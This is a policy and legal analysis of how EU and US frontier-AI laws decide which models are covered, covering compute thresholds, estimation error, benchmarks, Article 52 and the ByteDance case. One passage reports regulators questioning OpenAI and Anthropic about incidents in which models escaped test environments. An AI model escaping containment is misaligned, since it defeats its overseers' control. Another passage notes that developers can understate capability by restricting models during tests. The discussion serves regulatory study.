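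Public data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. Taken literally, though, the exemption would let a developer lower its count by publishing the synthetic data it had generated. Few developers would want to give that data to competitors, but one slightly over the threshold might.

Computing used for discarded data counts toward the threshold, but computing used for failed experiments does not, and some work resembles both. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of adapting an open-weight model, describes an automated search that ran 201 trial edits to the model's weights, after which the developers kept a small number for further training. The rejected trials resemble discarded data because the search needed them to find the good edits, but they also resemble failed experiments. The amount of computing was probably tiny here,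 but the classification would matter a great deal to a laboratory that trained twenty large candidates and released one.

Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent, and they must document their assumptions. With that margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, could mean a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission expects a provider to make its first estimate before the main training run and, if the figure is below the threshold, to keep monitoring its use of computing throughout the model's life. An honest underestimate at the start therefore does not excuse a provider that later finds it has crossed the threshold.

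The state statutes have no margin of error. Because their threshold is higher than Europe's, the borderline cases in America and Europe involve different companies. The run on 100,000 chips would pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 within four days at either utilisation, so its developer would have no grounds to dispute that the count exceeds it.

The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It calls this an indicative criterion, and in 2025 it thought few modifications would meet it.

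In the earlier example, company A trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B modified it with another 2 × 10^25. A third of A's figure is 3 × 10^25, so B would not normally become a provider. But if B cannot be expected to know A's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold. For an original model in the systemic-risk category, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. B used about six times as many, so it would normally become a provider. The outcome for the same modification can therefore depend on what A has disclosed, which gives B an incentive to estimate A's figure and to make the estimate high.

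### What outsiders can prove

Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by how far off they might be. It expects, with 90 per cent confidence, that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" entry, 10 of a "likely" one and about 31 of a "speculative" one. For a "confident" estimate of 1.03 × 10^26, that range runs from 3.4 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^26.

Even an estimate with a wide margin of error can meet the usual civil standard of proof. Suppose a confident estimate puts a model at 1.5 × 10^26, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26 is then about 73 per cent. A judge might accept this if the company offered nothing in reply, although the company could usually produce its own records. An estimate of 1.03 × 10^26 gives a chance of about 52 per cent, and few judges would be comfortable imposing a penalty on that basis.

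Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers had announced more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and that they added about two a month during 2024. Epoch AI's detailed list has 33, and puts only two of them above 10^26. One is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, which would still be over the states' threshold if the estimate were three times too high. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls this figure speculative and thinks the model probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI believed another 22 models were under 10^25 but could not confidently rule out that they were above it.

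Many of the entries on the list come from a third method, which estimates training compute from test scores. Epoch AI plots the scores of models whose training compute is known, fits a curve, and reads off the compute that would produce another model's scores. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. If the EU had relied on that estimate, it would have wrongly counted the model as above its threshold.

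Compute estimates also depend on judgement in less obvious ways. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of the compute used for GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 operations if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model did better on tests than its predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25. This is reasonable in a research database, but the company's lawyer could challenge it in court.

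Training compute is harder to measure for the newest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, a model from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have probably done larger runs since Grok 4 without publishing enough for anyone to measure them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from May 2026, says that only a handful of models were believed to exceed 10^26, but it relies on Epoch AI's work from 2025, so its figure is not independent evidence about 2026.

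Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80, and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median estimates for the end of 2028 of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (90 per cent interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306).

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch AI, which counts training runs, treats the two as one model. A regulator that counted each released variant separately would get a higher number. The forecasts are useful for deciding how many staff an enforcement office needs, but they are no evidence about whether a particular company's model is covered.

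If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading developers' largest runs will soon be well above 10^26 operations. A company whose largest run used 5 × 10^25 one year would use 2.5 × 10^26 the next. Most borderline cases would then be models from companies behind the leaders, or smaller models that the leaders release alongside their largest.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

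The state definitions don't depend on capability, but legislators chose compute as a proxy for it. A judge interpreting an unclear definition may want to know how well compute still predicts capability.

OpenAI's models provide some evidence that the link has weakened. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Its 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the states' threshold, though the GPT-4.5 figure is one of the low-precision estimates. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included, but the Commission's rules exclude experiments from which only the engineers learned, and the state definitions probably do too.

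Grok 4 is also evidence that a model's size and amount of training data are imperfect guides to its capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

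Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores because the two are correlated, so two cases with uncertain numbers don't show that compute has stopped mattering. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when models differ in compute by factors of a thousand. However, Epoch AI got that result by comparing models with similarly efficient training, and it did not try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The correlation is good enough to separate very large models from small ones, but it is much less useful for comparing two models close to the same threshold.

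Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, weakens the link between training compute and ability because the student also benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared two ways of training small models at equal compute, one using a reasoning model's worked-out answers and the other using ordinary instructions and replies. At 7 billion parameters, the models trained on worked-out answers achieved the best accuracy for their compute, and the result held at 14 billion. So two models with the same operation count can differ in ability because of their training data. The study tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters, and it does not show that a student below the threshold can match the best models above it.

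Fine-tuning has a similar effect with even less compute. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), far below the Commission's one-third criterion. Someone could therefore modify a model and change what it can do without becoming a provider. The paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

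The state definitions count reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by shifting computing to it, but the shift makes the total harder to estimate. During reinforcement learning the model generates text, and the chips often have to wait for data from memory, so their utilisation tends to be lower than in ordinary training. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent utilisation for a stage that ran at 20 per cent would get double the true figure. The attorney general in the fictional case could have arrived at 3 × 10^25 instead of 1.5 × 10^25 this way.

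A developer can make a trained model much more capable, without changing its weights, by using more computation when it answers. For example, the model can write a long chain of reasoning first, or produce a hundred answers from which the best is picked. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to this inference-time computation. A company could therefore train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, use a lot of computation at inference, and sell something as capable as a competitor's frontier model without its own model counting as one.

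*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes combining training compute and inference compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, ten times as much inference compute would make up for using a tenth as much training compute. This sum describes capability better than training compute alone, but it would be awkward as a legal definition. After a model is released, customers decide how much inference to use, so the same model could be covered when it worked on a hard problem but not when it answered a simple question. A legislature would have to set a standard amount of inference, and developers would dispute that amount.

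### Capability tests as proof

Anyone with access to a released model can test its capabilities without the developer's logs. This is the best argument for using capability tests as evidence, because it would remove the developer's greatest advantage in a dispute. In a memo, Sexton accepts compute as a workable measure for now but wants definitions to become capability-based as models improve.

Under the EU Act, the Commission will consider actual or forecast benchmark scores when a provider claims that its model is not among the most advanced. Choosing the tests is difficult because rankings can vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the institute's overall capabilities index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Both models are plainly among the most advanced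 on any measure, but the provider of a model a few points behind them could rely on its weakest subject while the Commission relied on its strongest.

A score should also come with an honest estimate of its uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the institute moved its index to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. This is useful in law because a tribunal could ask how likely it is that one model is at least as capable as another, and get a probability it could compare with the standard of proof.

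The result would still only measure performance on benchmarks. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the leaders on its index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. None met the standard it expects of employees. A high score therefore does not prove that a model has every ability a legislature might worry about, and a model with lower scores might be dangerous in a field the index barely covers.

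Developers could also influence the results. Companies usually want high scores, but one disputing coverage would want low ones. It could lower them by turning off the model's reasoning or denying it tools, without misreporting anything. Test design can also lower scores unintentionally. *Thomson* tested models with reasoning turned off in one of its experiments, and it notes that automated scoring heavily penalises answers in the wrong format, though format is a poor guide to whether a model knows the answer. A regulator that relied on tests would need to run them itself or have an independent party do so, using settings that bring out the model's full ability.

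Even perfect tests would not help much with the current American definitions, because a score is only indirect evidence of how many operations training took. In the fictional New York case, the two sides' totals are 9.5 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, a difference of about 16 per cent. Two models that far apart in training compute would probably get almost the same scores, and the usual error in estimating compute from scores is much larger than that difference.

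## How agencies have decided coverage so far

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have ruled publicly on a dispute over whether an AI model falls under a frontier-AI statute. Agencies mostly rely on companies to report when they are covered. In the closest example, the European Commission applied a debatable definition to an AI product when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine under a statute about online platforms.

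### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission (2026) says that during that year it received information from the providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. It still prefers to begin with these dialogues, but if they are not enough, it can demand information, test a model, require safety measures, impose fines or order a provider to withdraw the model from the market.

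A provider must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. It does this through EU SEND, an online platform that the Commission uses to keep such documents confidential. The AI Office may therefore have a fairly complete list of the models that providers consider covered, but outsiders can't see it.

*Article 52* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. As of early December 2026, the Commission seems to have published neither the list nor any formal designation of a model. A model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be covered even without a designation. But without the list, a company that builds products on somebody else's model may have to rely on the provider to say whether it is covered.

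Sources give two dates for the AI Office's first requests for information, 24 and 29 August 2026. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties. To decide who should receive these questions, the AI Office must have formed at least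 a provisional view of which models are covered.

That view is not binding, and a company could reply that its model is outside the category. It would need to answer carefully, because the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

These requests could also give the AI Office training records that outsiders lack. A provider that claims to be below the threshold might object that it cannot be asked to prove compliance with duties it does not have. The Office would probably answer that notifying the Commission is itself a duty, so it needs the records to check whether the provider should have notified. The Office seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a company could block an investigation into coverage by denying that it was covered.

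OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to accept that they are covered. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, although the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Only providers of systemic-risk models have this reporting duty. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. The Commission was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

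### Scientists and model evaluations

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel of 60 independent scientists that can alert the Commission to a model had recently held its first meeting. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing and evaluating models. The office has separate channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models. An engineer could use the whistleblower channel to report a provider that had not notified the Commission after a training run crossed the threshold.

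The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission appoint members of the scientific panel, without an open call for experts, to evaluate a model. When it checks an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership or staff with the provider, contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier evaluations for the Commission. The criteria do not mention whether the expert helped write the alert that led to the evaluation. A provider may comment on an expert's independence, and might well object if the same scientist helped write the alert and evaluated the model.

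Evaluators can get much better evidence of a model's capabilities than outsiders can. The Commission may demand access to the model's weights and source code, and the same level of access the provider gives its own employees. Providers may not impose technical limits that seriously interfere with the tests, and the Commission can make them turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. These rules make it harder for a company to lower its scores by restricting the model during testing. They don't specifically mention records of the original training run, so an evaluation is more useful for judging capability than for counting operations.

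The regulation also requires the Commission to send preliminary findings to any provider it proposes to fine and to allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider could use that reply to argue that its model was never covered. It can also ask to see the Commission's file, although its outside lawyers and technical experts may see more of it than its own staff can. None of these procedures applies when the Commission designates a model under Article 52.

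### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results in any format. To designate ChatGPT, the Commission had to decide that it met this definition and had enough users.

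The user count was not in dispute. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million was for ChatGPT's search function over the six months ending 31 March 2026. OpenAI would have had to overstate its users by a factor of 3.5 for the true number to be below the threshold of 45 million. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated the same day, was much closer. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives Roblox's figure as 46.6 million, less than 4 per cent above the threshold. A different way of counting inactive or duplicate accounts could easily have put Roblox below the threshold, but the company itself had reported a number above it.

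The Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the companies' methods of calculating them. It can therefore designate a service based on a reported figure and still question that figure later. This works well when a company reports being over the threshold, but much less well when it reports being just under.

The harder question was whether ChatGPT was a search engine at all. It often replies without searching the web, using only what it learned in training. When it does search, it usually writes an answer instead of listing links. OpenAI could have argued that a chatbot isn't an intermediary because it writes new text rather than carrying other people's information. The Commission could point to the words "in any format", which seem broad enough to include a written answer based on web pages.

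The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) explains the "hybrid service" reasoning in only two sentences. If being able to search the web is enough, a product can count as a search engine even when people mostly use it for something else. The announcement does not specify how much of a product's use must involve searching. In practice, the user threshold sets a limit, since OpenAI's figure covered only search.

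However, the designation names ChatGPT as a whole. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that the Commission might apply the strictest duties to the entire service or only to its search features. According to the announcement, the Commission can now investigate the functions behind each service and "any related system" where applicable, which suggests the broader approach. In a similar case in January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp because its Channels feature had 51.7 million monthly users, according to PPC Land.

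Mondaq concludes that what a service does matters more than what its owner calls it. A court could apply the same idea to the American definition of a foundation model. Selling a model as a "coding assistant" should not keep it outside the statute if the company trained it on broad data so that it could also write essays and answer medical questions. The idea would not help a court decide which operations count as training.

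The Commission took a long time to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months ending 30 September 2025. In April 2026, Chandler (2026), in *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*, relayed a German newspaper's report that the designation would come within days. The Commission announced it four months later, on 31 August. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that they had explored ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier. A similar delay under the AI Act could be more serious, because a developer might already have replaced its model by the time the Commission designated it.

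Before 31 August, ChatGPT was already subject to the general duties that the Digital Services Act places on search engines. The designation added the stricter ones. OpenAI had also been publishing user numbers for its search function under the Act, which would have made it awkward to argue afterwards that the function was not a search engine.

No court challenge by OpenAI had been reported by early December 2026. A company normally has two months and ten days from notification of a Commission decision to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. If OpenAI was notified on 31 August, the deadline was about 10 November. A case filed close to the deadline might not have been reported yet. If there is no case, the "hybrid service" reasoning will stand for ChatGPT, but no court will have confirmed it.

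The Commission may also revoke a designation if a service has fewer than 45 million monthly users for a whole year, and it ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025. A frontier model cannot leave its category in the same way, because the number of operations used to train it never goes down. However, its developer can stop being "large" if its revenue falls, and a legislature can raise the threshold.

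The American state statutes also lack the disclosure rule that made the ChatGPT case easy. The Digital Services Act requires most online platforms and search engines to publish user numbers every six months, even if they are below the threshold, so the Commission can see which services are approaching it. Under the state AI statutes, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, does not have to tell anyone, so an attorney general who wanted to check borderline cases would first have to identify them without such reports.

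### The federal government's classified benchmark

The federal term "covered frontier model" means something quite different from the states' "frontier model." The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, bases the category on a model's ability to carry out or assist with cyber operations. It directed several agencies to create a classified process for testing these abilities and to set a threshold. The definition does not depend on the amount of computing used in training, so a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could be covered federally but not by any of the three states.

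The order gives the Director of the National Security Agency the power to make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. The order does not specify who applies the threshold to each model, though the Director is the obvious choice.

Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or approval before a company releases a model.

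The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop the tests and design the voluntary scheme. The order does not require them to publish the threshold or the names of any models above it. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly how the NSA judged its model.

A developer that disagreed with the result would have little chance in court. The order says that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer might still be able to sue under another statute, but American courts generally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. A label in a voluntary scheme creates no duties for the developer, which can decline to cooperate. The developer's case would be stronger if Congress or another agency later attached consequences to the label, for instance by refusing to buy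 models that lacked it.

Some companies may want their models to be covered. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A company whose model narrowly missed the threshold could lose potential customers and would find the decision just as hard to challenge. It would also have trouble proving the NSA wrong, since it could not run the classified tests itself.

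### What the American states have done

California does not appear to have announced whether any particular developer is covered. New York and Illinois have had no cases to decide because their statutes are not yet in force. When developers register in New York, the state will have its first official list of companies that consider themselves covered. Its attorney general could start by looking for large AI companies missing from that list.

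Virkkunen told reporters in November that several American states were already investigating, according to ECO. She was discussing enforcement after the incidents at AI companies and did not name the states or the laws they were using. A state may investigate under computer-crime or consumer-protection law without deciding whether a model is a frontier model.

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose evidence, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California faces as it starts implementation. The statute fixes the threshold, so officials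 have limited room to make that choice, though the attorney general can choose whom to sue.

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious incidents, may also have to consider coverage when it decides whether a company filed one late. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works there, which suggests the office is hiring people who know the field. Another contributor has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, so some people who have thought carefully about California's definition now work for companies it probably covers.

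The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. SB 53 tells it to consider thresholds used in federal law and international standards, along with the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. It must also aim for definitions that are usable before training, simple and externally verifiable, meaning that outsiders can check them. Training compute, training cost and benchmark results each fall short on at least one of these criteria. A developer's revenue does better, but it measures the company and not the model:

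| Possible measure | Can a developer apply it before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from its plans for the run | Mostly, apart from disputes over what counts | Only roughly without the developer's records |
| Training cost | Yes, from its budget | Less so, because projects share staff and machines | Rarely |
| Benchmark results | No, it can only forecast them | No, because the choice of tests and settings matters | Yes, if they can use the model |
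| Developer's revenue | Yes, for the preceding year | Yes, unless the parties dispute who its affiliates are | Usually, if it publishes accounts |

Training compute is a reasonable choice if the department most wants developers to know their duties in advance, but benchmarks are better if it most wants outsiders to be able to check which models are covered. The department could partly avoid this choice by keeping the compute threshold and recommending that developers near it give their operation counts to an auditor. That would make the existing definition easier to check without changing which models it covers.

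*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticises SB 53 for relying on recommendations to keep its definitions current. ARI acknowledges that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. A yearly recommendation may therefore be enough in California, but the same arrangement in a federal statute would depend on Congress finding time to act.

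Even when everyone agrees that a company is a large frontier developer, they may disagree about whether its safety commitments cover a particular model. SB 53 requires such a company to write a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply extra safeguards to any model that "substantially helps" an amateur carry out a cyberattack. It tests a new model, decides that the model helps only moderately, and releases it without the safeguards. The attorney general could sue the company for breaking its framework, and the court would have to decide whether the model met the company's definition.

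The company would say that it knows best what its own words mean. The attorney general could borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. The rule would make sense here because a company could otherwise write vague promises and choose their meaning after testing the model. But if courts applied it too strictly, companies would have an incentive to promise less.

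## The EU presumption and what judges have required to rebut similar ones

The AI Act gives providers a formal way to argue that a model should not be covered, whereas the American states leave a developer to classify itself and perhaps be sued later. Article 52 sets out how a provider reports a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations, how it can ask for an exception, and how the Commission can apply the rules to a model that nobody has reported. No court appears to have applied Article 52 yet, but the EU's courts have decided several disputes about similar rules for online platforms.

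### Article 52 step by step

Suppose a European laboratory approves the budget on 1 March 2027 for a training run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold but far smaller than the largest runs. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so the laboratory has until 15 March, which is probably before training starts. The Commission asks in its guidelines for the operation count to two significant figures and an explanation of the estimate. Under Article 52, the notification must contain enough information to demonstrate that the model meets the condition, so the provider itself supplies the proof that it is covered.

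The extra duties for systemic-risk models begin when the model crosses the threshold, perhaps in May. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A provider that wants an exception may present arguments with its notification, and it bears the burden of proof. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and demonstrate that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission strongly advises the provider to include anything that is relevant to the model's abilities, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it will probably use. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. A provider with a good case might therefore spend months carrying out duties from which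 the Commission eventually releases it.

The Commission has committed to sending the provider a draft decision, hearing its response and giving it access to the file before rejecting its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, it confirms that the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignored them while waiting would have been in breach the whole time. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may reverse an acceptance that was based on incomplete or misleading information.

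A provider that never notifies the Commission risks a fine. The Commission can also designate the model itself, and the duties then again apply from the day the model met the condition.

The Commission may instead designate a model under the criteria in Annex XIII. It must then itself establish that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. However, the annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

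A provider may ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation once six months have passed. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

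Only providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII have this right to ask for reassessment. A provider that crossed the threshold, asked for an exception and was refused has no equivalent right, even if newer models have since far surpassed its own. It could still write to the Commission, but nothing in Article 52 requires the Commission to reassess the model.

### Capabilities or risks

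Article 52 has the provider show that its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", rather than that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities it is presumed to have.

Read literally, Article 52 is for models that have high-impact capabilities. It applies to a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51, which is having those capabilities, and lets the provider argue that the model should be exempt "although it meets that requirement". On this reading, a model as capable as the leading ones could be exempted, while the European laboratory, whose model is well behind them, would have no obvious procedure for pointing that out.

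The Commission avoids this result by relying on Article 3, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities cannot present the risk, so a provider may succeed by proving that its model is not among the most advanced. Recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, supports this approach. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the text, under which a model that meets the threshold "should be presumed" to belong in the systemic-risk category. The "requirement" that a provider concedes its model meets could then be the operation count alone. EU courts use recitals to interpret a statute's articles but not to contradict them. Because this recital clarifies an awkward phrase, the courts will probably accept the Commission's reading.

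A company whose model is plainly among the best can only use the literal reading and argue that its model is safe despite its abilities. The Commission allows for such cases in principle but will not accept safety measures as a reason for an exception, so it is unclear what would count as a "specific characteristic". Suppose a company removes virology and chemistry papers from the training data, and the model is excellent at mathematics but can answer few questions about pathogens. The company could call this gap a characteristic of the model, while the Commission could call the filtering a safety measure. The company has a reasonable argument, since "specific characteristic" must refer to something, but it would still have to show that the model poses no other systemic risk, such as enabling cyberattacks. A filter that blocks dangerous questions after training is much more clearly a safety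 measure.

The guidelines also narrow the duty to notify. Article 52 requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however little computing went into it. The guidelines require it only when a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the threshold for modifying somebody else's model, at least until the Commission adopts further criteria. A provider whose model matches the most advanced models after 6 × 10^24 operations would seem to have a duty to notify under the Act but not under the guidelines.

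Such a provider could not hold anyone outside the Commission to the guidelines, which state that only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do restrict the Commission somewhat. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without good reasons. The provider would therefore have a strong defence against a fine for failing to notify, but it could not use the guidelines to stop a court from reading the Act differently.

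### ByteDance's attempt to rebut a presumption

The closest judgment concerns the Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a platform that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The Act presumes that a company meets all three conditions if it has had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or has a market value of at least €75 billion, and its platform has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years.

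The Commission designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in September 2023. ByteDance challenged the decision before the General Court (2024) but accepted that it had passed the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the number required. ByteDance argued that the figures were misleading because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and it qualified only through a market value that came mainly from China. It also argued that it lacked an "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's, and that its users were free to go elsewhere because about 82 per cent of them also used Instagram and 77 per cent used Facebook.

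The court held that ByteDance had to prove its case and that the standard was high. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, which takes more than raising doubts but less than conclusively disproving the presumption.

ByteDance lost its argument about the ecosystem largely because it didn't support it. The court accepted that nobody should have to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption. But ByteDance could easily have listed its services in Europe and explained how they were connected, and no one was better placed to do so.

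The figures on shared users were evidence, but not enough to rebut the presumption. On every social network in ByteDance's data, more than 65 per cent of users also used two others, so if such overlap were enough, almost no social network could be a gateway. The figures also did not show how much time people spent on each service. ByteDance's evidence that businesses engaged little with TikTok was also limited, because it covered only the small proportion of business users who had formally registered.

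ByteDance also pointed out that the Commission had accepted Microsoft's arguments about the Bing search engine and Edge browser. The court found those cases quite different. Microsoft had produced data showing that Bing accounted for 3.6 per cent of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge was ten times smaller than Google's Chrome. TikTok was already about half the size of Facebook or Instagram.

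In court, ByteDance offered a new comparison between TikTok's user numbers and the combined total for nine platforms. The judges refused to consider it because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. They would have made an exception only if ByteDance had been answering a point it had no earlier chance to comment on. They also upheld the Commission's refusal to consider general policy arguments, such as the claim that designation would hinder a company trying to compete with Meta, because these did not address any particular presumption.

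The Commission also made mistakes when it dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover and advertising figures as irrelevant and gave ByteDance no chance to respond to its finding that the company did have an ecosystem. These mistakes did not change the outcome, because the Commission's other reasons were enough to support the decision.

ByteDance appealed, and the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard the case in May 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status*). The company argued that it only had to call its status into question, not prove it wrong outright (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). In response to the argument about shared users, the Commission said that particular groups may depend on TikTok even if most people also use other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper'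 status at Europe's top court*).

On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an advocate general advising the court, recommended that ByteDance lose. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule in the coming months. The General Court's account of the standard of proof is therefore likely to stand but is not yet final.

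The European laboratory has a better case than ByteDance had. If the largest known training run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the laboratory's run was about 36 times smaller, which makes its position more like Bing's than TikTok's. The Commission has also said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. But the laboratory would also need test results, because a small training run can still produce a very capable model, and a court that follows *ByteDance* would expect data comparing the model with the leading ones.

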